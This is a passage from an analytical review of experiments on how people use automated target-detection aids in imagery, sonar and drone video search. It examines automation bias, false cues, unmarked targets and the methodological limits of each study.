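Even an aid that was wrong on half the images raised accuracy from 80% to 87%. When the boxes were right, people answered almost every image correctly, a gain of nearly 20 points over unaided search. When the boxes were wrong, people did about as well as they would have done alone.

This result depends on how easily people could dismiss the false cues. One look inside the box was enough to see that the letter was not a T. Anyone who stopped searching there would also have been right if the image contained no target. A working detector's false cues are usually harder to dismiss, so the finding that a 50% aid is worth having may not hold for imagery.

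Participants also varied in how carefully they checked the boxes. At the end, they estimated the aid's accuracy. Among those with the 50% aid, people who estimated correctly had given the right answer for 85% of its errors, compared with 67% for people who overestimated it. Matzen and colleagues suggest that trusting the aid too much stopped people from searching. It could equally be that people who didn't search missed the unmarked targets and so overestimated the aid.

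### Why a good aid's misses are hard to catch

People may overlook a good aid's rare misses partly because searching for them would find few targets, as the last column of the table suggests. With the 95% aid, 48 images had no box, and only two of those contained a target. An unaided search took about five seconds per image, so checking all 48 would take about four minutes and, at the unaided success rate, find one or two targets. For someone earning $2 for the whole task, skipping that search is not obviously a mistake.

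This makes it hard to call the behaviour automation bias, because the evidence favoured "absent" when there was no box. The same behaviour is dangerous in an intelligence agency because missing a launcher does far more harm than missing a T.

The third experiment examined the effect of different errors more closely, using 587 ordinary online workers and aids with different mixtures of errors. The table gives the percentage of unmarked targets that people found. It leaves out the lists in which every error combined a false cue with an unmarked target.

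| Aid's errors | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unmarked targets | 48 | 43 | 37 |
| Two-thirds unmarked targets, one-third false cues | 46 | 39 | 26 |
| Half of each | 41 | 30 | 36 |
| One-third unmarked targets, two-thirds false cues | 44 | 33 | 44 |

People found fewer than half of the unmarked targets in every condition. The share they found fell from the 70% aid to the 90% aid by a statistically significant amount only in the second row. It also fell steadily in the first row, though by an amount that could be chance, and it didn't fall in the last row.

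Matzen and colleagues think that frequent false cues may keep people alert, because they are easy to notice and show that the aid makes mistakes. With the 90% aid, people caught 50% of the false cues when these made up a third of its errors and 89% when they made up two-thirds. Detection of unmarked targets also rose, from 26% to 44%, but not significantly.

A more accurate aid can be the better choice even if people catch a smaller share of its misses, because it misses fewer targets. In the top row of the table, each participant saw 36 unmarked targets with the 70% aid, 24 with the 80% aid and 12 with the 90% aid. On average, they overlooked about 19, 14 and 8 of these, respectively.

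Response times suggest that in many of these misses, participants looked for the target and failed to find it. When the aid left a target unmarked, wrong answers took about as long as correct ones. With false cues, wrong answers were faster than correct ones, so those participants, a minority, had probably accepted the box without checking it. When all the errors were false cues, five participants accepted nearly all of them from the 70% aid, and 11 did so from the 90% aid.

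Comparing the 26% to 48% in the table with the 74% that people found unaided exaggerates the harm. Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 60% or failed several attention checks. This removed 21 of the 58 unaided participants, many of whom had been clicking at random, but only 82 of 669 in the third experiment, where a careless worker could score at least 70% by following the boxes. The aided groups therefore kept some people who would have been excluded if they had worked unaided.

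### Telling people what to watch for

The fourth and fifth experiments tested whether instructions could help. About 600 ordinary workers saw the images that the master workers had seen with the 70%, 80% and 90% aids. Some instructions stressed one type of image, and others warned about one type of error. The table again shows the percentage of unmarked targets found, counting only images without a box.

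| Instruction | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify all images correctly | 28 | 20 | 30 |
| Images with a target matter most | 28 | 29 | 35 |
| Images without a target matter most | 51 | 36 | 38 |
| Watch for any error by the aid | 35 | 35 | 41 |
| Watch for false cues | 19 | 31 | 38 |
| Watch for unmarked targets | 30 | 31 | 32 |

The warning about unmarked targets did not measurably help people find them. A general warning about errors worked slightly better than a general request to be accurate. Stressing the images that had no target worked best, which seems counterintuitive.

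Matzen and colleagues attribute this to what participants saw. An image with an unmarked target has no box, so at first it looks like an image without a target. Participants who wanted to get the empty images right searched the unboxed ones thoroughly and found some of the targets. When they missed one, they also took longer to answer than the other groups did, so they had usually made a real search first.

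Instructions could apply this advice by giving analysts a task, such as confirming that the unmarked area is empty, instead of warning them that the software makes mistakes. No one in the programme tested this on analysts. Stronger wording may also work. Matzen and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which telling people not to use the cues at all improved their performance on images where the aid was wrong.

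The choice of participants made more difference than any instruction. On the same images, master workers whose instructions had no special emphasis had found 66%, 67% and 52% of the unmarked targets. Ordinary workers who were simply asked to be accurate found 28%, 20% and 30%. Matzen and colleagues regard low motivation as a major limitation of their study. Professional analysts have more reason to care, so the percentages for ordinary workers do not reliably indicate how many targets analysts would miss.

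### From letters to cooling towers

The Sandia team also used photographs of real structures. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked people to look for hyperboloid cooling towers, the large, narrow-waisted towers found at many power stations. Other images contained windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. The simulated aid was right 80% of the time. Most participants were online workers, but a few of Sandia's own experts on the nuclear fuel cycle did the same task.

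Boxes improved the online workers' accuracy in letter search whether or not there was a target. But *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) shows that with photographs, their accuracy on images without a tower fell when they had the aid. Many were presumably unsure what counted as a hyperboloid tower and deferred to the box.

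In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) also found that leaving a target unmarked lowered accuracy in letter search whether or not the aid boxed something else. With the towers, the harm seemed smaller when the aid boxed the wrong object, but that may mean only that more people believed the box and answered "present", which happened to be correct.

The experts' results were closer to those from letter search. Correct outputs helped them, and they did better with false cues than with towers the aid left unmarked. In *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum and colleagues conclude that letter search and the tower task have similar implications when the participants are experts.

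However, letter searchers found fewer unmarked targets with an aid than people did without one, whereas the experts found unmarked towers about as often as they found towers unaided. The missing box therefore appeared to do the experts no harm. With so few experts, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate loss, but it provides no evidence that the large losses in letter search would recur among specialists.

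Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, also found different patterns in letter search and a safeguards task. They recommend testing an aid on the task it is meant for, especially when the targets are vague or hard to define. That seems right, because letter search can help isolate a mechanism, such as the effect of easy false cues on vigilance, but the size of the effect has to be measured on the imagery itself.

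All the Sandia results also depend on simulated errors. Matzen and colleagues matched the letters' positions and shades of grey across conditions, so the unmarked Ts were no fainter than the marked ones and a drop in detection could be attributed to the missing box. The targets a real detector leaves unmarked may be harder to see than the ones it marks, or they may be easy to see but set against an unfamiliar background. The Sandia percentages could therefore be too high or too low for a real detector.

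Gastelum and colleagues nevertheless recommend lower thresholds for safeguards tools. They reason that an analyst who is unsure about a marked object can ask a colleague, but nobody is likely to revisit an image that both the aid and the analyst passed over. The argument is strongest when false cues are few and quick to dismiss. In a wide search for rare targets, checking the extra boxes would take time the analyst could have spent searching the unmarked area.

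### Trained operators and sonar images

Smith and colleagues recruited active-duty US military personnel who had trained to find threats on the sea floor, and analysed results from 36 of them. The images were sonar scans from practice missions, with artificial targets added. Each scan contained five targets of the main type and five of other types, and participants had up to three hours to search it.

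The aid drew dashed circles around possible targets of the main type, and participants accepted or rejected each one. The aid was simulated and imitated the error rates of systems in service, which are secret. Each participant completed four sessions while staying awake for more than 24 hours. They worked without the aid in one session, in the morning or early evening of the first day.

While participants were still fairly alert, they found almost the same share of the main targets with the aid (79.4%) as without it (78.7%). Searches took an average of 103 minutes with the aid and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference was weak.

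Fatigue did not lower the hit rate either, which was 80.5% in the session after midnight and 78.3% the next morning. By then participants had become more confident in their false reports, and their trust in the aid had fallen from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. The experiment did not test tired operators without the aid, so the steady hit rate is not evidence that the aid protected them. Smith and colleagues think experience is the more likely explanation, because operators in their earlier study also kept up their performance without an aid.

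The study does not report how many unmarked targets people found, and that number could have changed even if the total stayed steady. The formula for the team hit rate gives a rough estimate. Participants accepted about 78% of the correct cues in the first aided session, 83% after midnight and 81% the next morning. If the aid marked four of the five main targets in each scan, participants would have had to find about 84%, 72% and 69% of the unmarked targets in those sessions to reach the hit rates that Smith and colleagues measured.

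On that assumption, alert operators were not neglecting the unmarked area, but tired ones may have begun to. However, each session would have included only 36 unmarked targets across the whole group, too few to establish a decline of that size. The estimates also depend on the aid's hit rate. If it marked nine targets in ten, the estimate for the last morning would be about 58%.

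## False cues and wrong identifications that people accept

In the letter search by Matzen and colleagues, people usually needed only one look to dismiss a false cue. But when a false cue marks something that resembles a target, a person may look straight at it and still report it as a target.

People can accept an aid's error at two steps. While searching, they may accept a mark on something that is not a target, such as a tank symbol over a house. After finding an object, they may accept the wrong name for it, such as "enemy" for a friendly aircraft. They often have to keep searching for the real target to reject a false mark, whereas they can reject a wrong name by judging one object if they know what the alternatives look like.

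### Highlights on the wrong target

Conejo (1998), in *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, tested whether pilots would be misled by a map that highlighted the wrong target. Eighteen student pilots with private licences each flew 20 simulated approaches of about three minutes. Before each approach, they had ten seconds to study a map and read a description of the target, which was either man-made or a natural feature such as a hill. During the flight they had a moving electronic map, which on some approaches showed one object in bright red. Pilots said "fire" when they were certain they had found the target and "abort" when they were certain it was not there.

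A wrong highlight marked a nearby object that resembled the target, such as a neighbouring hill. The real target was also in view on some of these flights and missing on others. Conejo expected pilots to choose the wrong object most readily when the real target was missing, because they would then have no correct object to choose instead.

Wrong highlights made performance worse, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Pilots earned up to three points per flight for being right and confident. They averaged 2.63 points with a correct highlight and 2.32 without one, and took about 50 seconds to spot the target either way. On some flights, Conejo also highlighted a landmark near the target, always correctly, so that pilots could notice a misplaced target highlight, but wrong target highlights still made performance worse. Conejo recommended against highlighting targets unless the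 highlights are guaranteed to be accurate.

That recommendation goes further than the results justify, because the aid was very poor. The thesis describes the highlighting as 60% valid, but this figure counts flights without a highlight as valid. According to its list of conditions, each pilot saw eight wrong highlights and only four to seven correct ones. The experiment is evidence that an aid that is wrong more often than right can mislead people, even after a warning that it makes mistakes, but it doesn't show that a much better aid would do more harm than good.

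The size of the harm is also uncertain. Conejo looked for it among the highlighted flights, where wrong and correct highlights appeared on different approaches, and some approaches may have been harder than others. Similarly, the images on which all of See and colleagues' cues were false may have been harder than the rest.

### Tank symbols over houses

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared false cues with unmarked targets. They recruited students and paid online workers and analysed results from 140 of them. Participants clicked on every tank they could find in computer-generated pictures of grassland with trees and buildings. A simulated aid placed tank symbols in the scene, imitating augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the world.

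One group's aid put a symbol over every tank but also over some houses. The other group's aid never marked a house but missed some tanks. The reliability of both aids ranged from 25% to 100%, and all participants also searched some scenes without an aid.

When the aid marked every tank but also marked houses, even a fairly small number of these false cues made people miss more tanks than they did without an aid. Leaving tanks unmarked never made people do worse than they did alone. Overall, people whose aid marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose aid left tanks unmarked.

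Monfort and colleagues think the extra symbols overwhelmed people and made them give up. People spent less time on each scene as false cues became more common, and more time as unmarked tanks became more common. Excessive trust does not explain the damage well, since neither group ever trusted the aid more than they trusted themselves, and trust was similar for both kinds of error.

However, the two groups did not have the same number of tanks to find. Each level of reliability involved 36 objects. At 25% reliability, the group with unmarked tanks had 36 tanks, nine of them marked, while the group with false cues had nine tanks and 27 marked houses. The scarcity of tanks in the false-cue group could therefore explain its shorter searches and, through the low-prevalence effect, some of its extra misses.

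The false reports also don't clearly support Monfort and colleagues' conclusion that people became more willing to accept false cues as these became more common. They measured the share of clicks that landed on something other than a tank, which rises with the number of marked houses even if people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose someone always clicks on 90% of the tanks and 10% of the marked houses. About 2% of their clicks would be wrong with the 85% aid, which marks 30 tanks and six houses, compared with 25% with the 25% aid.

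False cues did more harm at longer distances. People missed the most tanks when the tanks were far away and the scene contained many false cues. They were also more likely to click on a house with a symbol when it was far away. A house 700 metres away takes up so little of the screen that people can see little to contradict the symbol. People also most need help finding distant targets, where the aid's cues are hardest to check.

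These results seem to conflict with those from the letter search, where people caught most false cues but overlooked many unmarked targets. Differences between the pictures probably explain this. The tanks stood in the open with nothing in front of them, so people could find an unmarked one fairly easily. In the letter search, the T was hard to find, but a wrongly boxed letter was easy to rule out. Monfort and colleagues accept that the pattern might reverse in a harder search.

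The conflict matters when someone sets the aid's threshold. Gastelum and colleagues recommended low thresholds for nuclear safeguards so that fewer targets go unmarked. Monfort and colleagues warn that soldiers who can adjust the threshold may lower it too far, get more false cues and miss more targets as a result. The better threshold for a task depends on how easily people find unmarked targets and reject false cues in the imagery they use.

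### The arrow people followed most

An experiment with an aid that was always right shows why people value a strong cue. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 24 people search a real room for one of 32 objects built from toy blocks. The participants wore a headset that cued them with an arrow pointing towards the target, a small overhead map highlighting its position, or a picture of it.

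People took 10.2 seconds to find the target without a cue, 9.2 with the picture, 6.7 with the map and 4.9 with the arrow. The arrow also reduced errors from 18.8% to 7.3%.

A simple model of search explains the time saved. If people inspect objects one by one until they reach the target, then

search time = a + nT/2

where n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to inspect and reject one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The 2 is there because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half the objects. An arrow leaves only one object to inspect, which reduces the time to a + T. Warden and colleagues later estimated from these results that a was about 4.6 seconds and T about a third of a second.

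The same team then introduced errors into the cues. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 psychology students study a picture of a target for five seconds, then search for it in a room with 48 block objects. The cues were always right for half the students. The others were warned that the cues might be unreliable, and their cues were wrong on 17% of trials.

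On those trials the target was not in the room. The arrow and the map led instead to a lookalike that differed from it in two respects, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present".

Students using the arrow were right 89% of the time when it was correct, the highest accuracy with any cue, and 13% of the time when it was wrong, which was among the lowest. The map produced nearly the same results. With the picture, accuracy was 80% on ordinary trials and 43% when the target was missing. (The paper also gives 57% for accuracy when the target was missing, but this appears to be the error rate.)

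The likely reason is that the arrow saves time by removing comparisons that might have exposed the error. Someone who follows an arrow inspects one object and checks it against a memory that is several seconds old. If the object roughly fits, they see no better match that would make them doubt it. Anyone who does doubt it must search the other 47 objects to be sure the target isn't among them, which is the work the arrow was supposed to save.

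People took longer to respond when the arrow pointed to the wrong object, so some had probably noticed a mismatch but selected that object anyway.

The comparison between arrow and picture may exaggerate how much the arrow misled people. The picture was never wrong, because it kept showing the true target after a lookalike had replaced that target in the scene. Students with the picture still made errors on 57% of these trials, so the lookalikes must have been very convincing. The error rate with the arrow was 30 percentage points higher, but some of that gap may be due to memory, since students using the arrow could no longer see the target's picture. A headset that showed both the arrow and the picture would help separate the arrow's effect from that of memory.

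The percentages for wrong cues also come from few trials. Each of the 28 students saw two wrong arrows, 56 in total, and students responded correctly to only about seven. The difference between the arrow and the picture was still large and statistically significant.

The arrow improved overall accuracy despite its errors. With a 17% error rate, the figures above imply an accuracy of about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture, compared with 65% without a cue. If people reacted to each wrong cue the same way regardless of how common wrong cues were, the picture would give higher accuracy than the arrow once the arrow was wrong on about 23% of trials, and the arrow would become worse than no cue at about 32%. These limits are rough because people would probably grow more cautious before errors became that common.

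Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with soldiers, in which a cue was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped more than a handheld display when the cue was right, but did more harm when the cue marked a non-target. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to students searching for toy blocks.

### Wrong names for vehicles and aircraft

An aid can also identify an object that the person has already found. Zelnio and Fendley asked 30 participants to classify vehicles in optical, infrared and SAR images, and tested four forms of advice. Participants were right 63.7% of the time without advice and between 81% and 87% with it. They relied on the advice most with SAR images.

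It makes sense to rely more on advice when the image is hard to read, but that is also when a person is least able to notice that the advice is wrong. High overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an aid names 90% of vehicles correctly, and people using it are right on 95% of those but on only 15% of the rest. Their overall accuracy would be 87%, even though they failed to correct most of the aid's errors.

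An experimenter can measure how often people accept a wrong identification by asking for an answer, giving advice and then asking again. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used this method in *What is Human in Judgment?* to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. They drew the public sample from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). To match the cadets, they kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

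Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in others that testing was still under way.

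Kahn and colleagues analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

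The real difference between the public and the cadets may be larger. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can change someone's mind only if their first answer was right. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, so the public had fewer right answers that wrong advice could change. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, the public abandoned roughly a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about a tenth.

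Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias. A simpler explanation is that many members of the public may not have learned to do the task, since a practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill.

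The public changed their answers on 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, and the cadets on 6.5% and 6.1%, so it is also unclear whether the participants were responding to automation in particular. The adviser's testing made more difference to the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been extensive.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is misleading. The public received correct advice on roughly 800 of the trials analysed, so the 718 rejections counted in the study would mean that people refused it nine times out of ten. The count must include many people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

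In the full sample of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias varied with background in AI. Kahn and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. This would be a reason to give analysts more than a brief introduction to the aid, but neither study tested training.

### A coloured sight in a drone's view

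People in the aircraft task chose an answer before they saw any advice, but in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), participants saw the advice first. Seventeen people, aged 24 on average, watched a simulated drone's view through a virtual-reality headset. As each object appeared, a sight was shown over it, coloured red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it did not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". They knew the AI was not perfect and that the decision was theirs.

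In low light, participants were right on only 43.5% of trials when the colour was wrong, which is worse than guessing. They averaged about 84.5% across all low-light trials.

Most of the advice that Baker and colleagues describe as deceptive was correct. Simulated two-person teams, made by combining participants' separate answers, were right 91.7% of the time with correct colours, 46.5% with wrong ones and 84.5% overall, which implies that about 16% of the colours were wrong. Someone who always pressed the button that matched the colour would therefore have scored about 84%. In low light, participants did no better on average than if they had always followed the AI.

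Simulated teams that combined eight participants' answers by majority vote were still right only 42.7% of the time when the colours were wrong, compared with 99% when they were correct. Voting corrects mistakes that people make independently, but here the same wrong colour had misled most of the group. An agency that asks several analysts to check a detection should therefore hide the aid's label from at least some of them.

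Participants' confidence was also a poor sign of whether they were right. After a wrong colour, only about 58% of the answers they gave with very high confidence were correct.

The researchers also recorded participants' electrical brain activity and trained software to predict from it whether each participant would answer correctly. Teams based on these predictions were right on 68.3% of the trials with wrong colours. Baker and colleagues infer that the visual parts of the brain had recognised the object even when the person then followed the colour. If so, these errors arose when people weighed the advice against what they saw, and a clearer image might not have prevented them. This inference is tentative because there were only 17 participants, who each saw perhaps two dozen wrong colours in low light. The software may also have been scored partly on trials used to train it, which would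 make it look more accurate than it was.

### Random advice about enemies and civilians

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people advice that was no better than chance. They framed the task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online.

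On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each. Every picture had a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

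When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy on those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, and it disagreed on half the trials, so accuracy over the whole task fell about half as much.

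The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers about as often for a physically present robot as for a projected one. In the second experiment, they changed their answers 65.1% of the time when a machine only displayed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. This comparison is useful for applying the result to software aids that have no face or voice.

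Participants still gave some weight to their own judgement, as those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident to begin with. In the first experiment, the published figures imply that participants changed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones when the robot disagreed, assuming that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not it went on to disagree. For the second experiment, the same calculation gives 62% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones. This second result conflicts with the paper's statistical model, in which participants were less likely to change right answers, so it is unclear how well they held on to those answers.

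Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had little evidence that the robot was unreliable. It had told them it could make mistakes but was programmed to process images, and nobody told them which answers were right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot better at the task than themselves. Someone who believes that should change a doubtful answer when the robot disagrees.

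The random robot disagreed with a typical participant in the first experiment on about six of the 12 trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time would still have disagreed on about four. Few people would notice a difference of two trials, so the frequency of disagreement was unlikely to make participants suspicious.

The experiment differs most from an analyst's work in that participants could not check the advice. They had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had disappeared, and although they could study the picture for as long as they liked, it did not help. Holbrook and colleagues say they were not trying to model how the military identifies targets. Their result is best read as a warning about decisions made after the evidence is gone, such as when an analyst sees a vehicle for a second before it drives under trees and then has only the aid's label to rely on.

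### When people can catch the error

The experiments differ in three ways that affect how easily people can resist a wrong cue or name.

| Study | Did people judge before seeing the advice? | How often was the aid right? | Could looking expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conejo, highlighted maps | No | Wrong more often than right | Yes, by matching the description, map and landscape |
| Monfort and colleagues, false cues | No | 25% to 100% of symbols | Easily nearby, less easily far away |
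| Warden and colleagues, wrong arrows | No | 83% | Only by comparison with a remembered picture |
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | Yes | About half the time | Yes, for people who had learned the features |
| Baker and colleagues, low light | No | About 84% | Perhaps, within 2.5 seconds |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Yes | Half the time | No |

The ability to check the advice seems to matter most. In both the aircraft and drone-warfare tasks, people chose between two answers before receiving advice that was right about half the time. Yet they gave up far more of their right answers in the drone-warfare task, where looking at the picture could not help them. Skill also seems to matter, since the cadets in the aircraft task were better at recognising the aircraft and followed wrong advice less often. The tasks differed in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. But it gives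 some reason to expect working analysts to accept fewer wrong identifications than students and online volunteers do, at least for imagery they know well.

What counts as a user's mistake depends partly on how often the aid is right. Someone who follows every cue from an aid that is right five times out of six will accept every error, but may still do better than they would alone. Students using the arrow were right about 76% of the time, but would have been right 83% of the time if they had always followed it. They rejected or missed some correct arrows and caught very few of the wrong ones. Random advice makes over-reliance easier to measure, but we learn little from it about how people would treat an aid they had some reason to trust.

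Asking people to judge before they see the advice makes an experiment easier to interpret, because it shows which answers the advice changed. It might also protect people from wrong advice by making them form their own view first. None of these studies tested for this protection by giving the same wrong advice before the judgement in one condition and after it in another. People often changed their answers in the drone-warfare task, which suggests that judging first offers little protection to someone who has nothing left to check.

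When analysts are naming targets, an agency could easily hide the aid's label until they have entered their own. Doing the same with cues during search would take much more time, because analysts would have to look through the whole image before seeing any cues and would lose most of the time the aid was meant to save.

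## Aids for drone and infrared video

An analyst who doubts a cue on a still image can look again, but in live video the object may already have left the screen. If the analyst rewinds to check it, they miss what the drone is filming in the meantime.

Controlled evidence about people using aids is more limited for video than for still images. The main video experiments had 10, 18 and 22 participants, and only the one with 10 used a working algorithm. Infrared video has been studied even less. Turner's 12 participants watched it without an aid, and the pilots in the F-16 trial had to follow the recogniser's advice.

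### A few seconds on screen

*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes four Air Force experiments, three of them with video from small drones. In one of those three, the drone flew about 53 metres above the ground at 11 metres a second, with its camera tilted 45 degrees downwards. On flat ground, a parked vehicle straight ahead would have crossed the picture in four or five seconds.

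Flying lower makes targets look larger but gives people less time to see them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance* that they knew of no earlier work that had measured how hard the task becomes at the extremes.

Movement draws the eye, which helps people notice a moving truck but may distract them from a parked one. People also seem to find video easier to interpret than stills. When Carretta and colleagues showed 24 Air Force employees a photograph and a 15-second clip of the same kinds of target, 22 of them rated the clip higher, though they only had to study a target, not search for one.

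Video also makes an aid's cues unstable. Many detectors process each frame separately, as the face detector in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) does, so a truck's box flickers on and off if its score keeps crossing the threshold.

Engineers can reduce the flicker by showing a cue only after several detections in the same place. Suppose a detector marks a truck in 70% of frames and a rock in 5%, and the display requires three detections in five frames. If the results were independent from frame to frame, the truck would meet this requirement 84% of the time and the rock about 0.1% of the time. In practice, a rock that looks like a truck in one frame probably looks like one in the next, so the rule removes fewer false cues than it would if the results were independent.

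### Several feeds at once

The Air Force wanted one person to supervise several drones, so Carretta and colleagues tested how many feeds people could watch. In the first experiment, 24 employees searched one-minute clips of real drone video for targets such as tanks and a missile launcher. They watched one, two or four clips at a time and also counted man-made objects.

Participants found about 75% of the targets however many clips they watched. False alarms rose from an average of 1.4 with one clip to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four, but the number per clip hardly changed. Detection depended more on how long a target stayed in view (a correlation of 0.70).

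The second experiment added a simulated aid. Eighteen employees, a third of whom had some experience with drones, watched five-minute simulated flights along roads lined with parked vehicles. Each flight passed 250 vehicles, and the targets were the ten sport-utility vehicles with open tailgates. With four feeds, more than three vehicles went by every second.

Six people worked without an aid. Another six had an aid that put magenta corners around nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles in each feed. The last six had an aid that marked six targets and five other vehicles. Both aids made 11 marks per feed and differed only in how many were right. The table shows the percentage of targets that each group found.

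| | One feed | Two feeds | Four feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 97.5 | 96.7 | 91.5 |
| Aid marking 60% of targets | 97.5 | 96.7 | 89.6 |
| Aid marking 90% of targets | 97.5 | 94.6 | 91.3 |

Neither aid significantly affected detection. False alarms were rare in every group. Workload ratings rose from 11 out of 100 with one feed to 56 with four, and the aids did not reduce them.

Carretta and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for an aid to help. This explanation is convincing for one video feed but less convincing for four. With four feeds, people without an aid missed 8.5% of the targets, and the better aid would have marked about nine in ten of those. If people had used it perfectly, they could have detected about 99% of the targets.

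Their other explanation fits the four-feed result better. A coloured mark helps only someone who is looking at the right feed, so people still had to scan all four. But with six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

With four feeds, people using the weaker aid must have found at least 74% of the targets it left unmarked, even if they confirmed every target it marked, so they were clearly still searching for themselves. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 13% for the better aid, so its users could have neglected the unmarked targets without much effect on the total.

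Carretta and colleagues recommend trying audio and touch cues, since these could direct attention to a feed nobody is watching. *Target Acquisition with UAVS* reports that visual, spatial-audio and touch cues all improved target acquisition by similar amounts compared with no cue. Audio and touch cues can therefore work, but the advantage over visual cues that Carretta and colleagues hoped for would have to come when people monitor several screens.

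The third experiment used real video again, without an aid. Sixteen employees found 78% of the targets when watching one feed and 68% when watching four, but the clips differed, so the number of feeds may not explain the drop. Halving the width and height of the pictures did not change detection, but with four feeds it raised the average number of false alarms from 1.9 to 3.3.

People found 95% of the targets in the simulation, where the picture had no interference or overexposure, but far fewer in the real video. An aid might therefore be more useful with real video, but the Air Force tested its aids only on simulated flights.

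In a separate experiment in 2012, operators watched four simulated feeds and judged whether a target was present at each of a series of points. Their accuracy varied significantly with combinations of the drone's altitude, speed and viewing angle. The experimenters used the results to build a statistical model that predicted when an operator was likely to be wrong. They planned to connect the model to a flight planner, which could send a drone back for another look.

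A second look gives the operator better evidence, whereas a cue gives the software's prediction. In a later demonstration of the idea, revisits raised accuracy by at least 14 percentage points for each of three people. But all three belonged to the research team, and the simulation could nearly always provide the view the planner requested. A real drone may not have enough fuel or time to return, and a vehicle may have driven away.

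### Marking things that move

*Pilot study on real-time motion detection in UAS video data* (Hild, Krüger and colleagues, 2017), a study from Germany, tested a working motion-detection algorithm. Ten people searched drone video for moving targets, once with the algorithm and once without it.

Detecting motion from a drone is difficult because the camera's movement shifts the whole scene. Software typically lines up successive frames to cancel that movement, then looks for anything that still changes position. This can reveal a vehicle too small to recognise by shape, but it cannot find one that is parked.

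An aid like this adds work because the user has to select the moving objects it finds. Hild and colleagues therefore compared selecting objects with a mouse and by gaze, using an eye tracker. They report that gaze input and the algorithm together increased correct selections "up to 62%" and reduced workload.

That figure could mean that correct selections rose by as much as 62%, or that they rose to 62% of the targets. The result also reflects two changes combined. Clicking on a small moving object is awkward, so part of the gain may have come from easier selection rather than from the algorithm's ability to find targets. Hild and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and it is best treated as evidence that this kind of aid can help, though the size of the benefit is still unknown.

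The German aid picked out movement in video and came with a faster way to respond, whereas the Air Force aid marked parked vehicles that people could already find. Carretta and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment on infrared imagery by Janson and others, in which cues made people more confident but no more accurate. Those people could also locate targets well without help.

### Still images instead of video

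Another aid, serial visual presentation, replaces the moving video with a series of still images of the ground, shown at a rate that keeps up with the drone. The drone covers the same area in the same time, but each object stays in one place on the screen until the image changes, so the searcher's eyes don't have to follow it.

In *Assisting search and rescue through visual Attention*, Mardell tested six formats for showing aerial photographs to people searching for someone lost in the wilderness. Participants were more successful with still images than with a scrolling view. Cutting the images into smaller tiles, each shown for a shorter time, made little difference. The plain still image was the most effective format.

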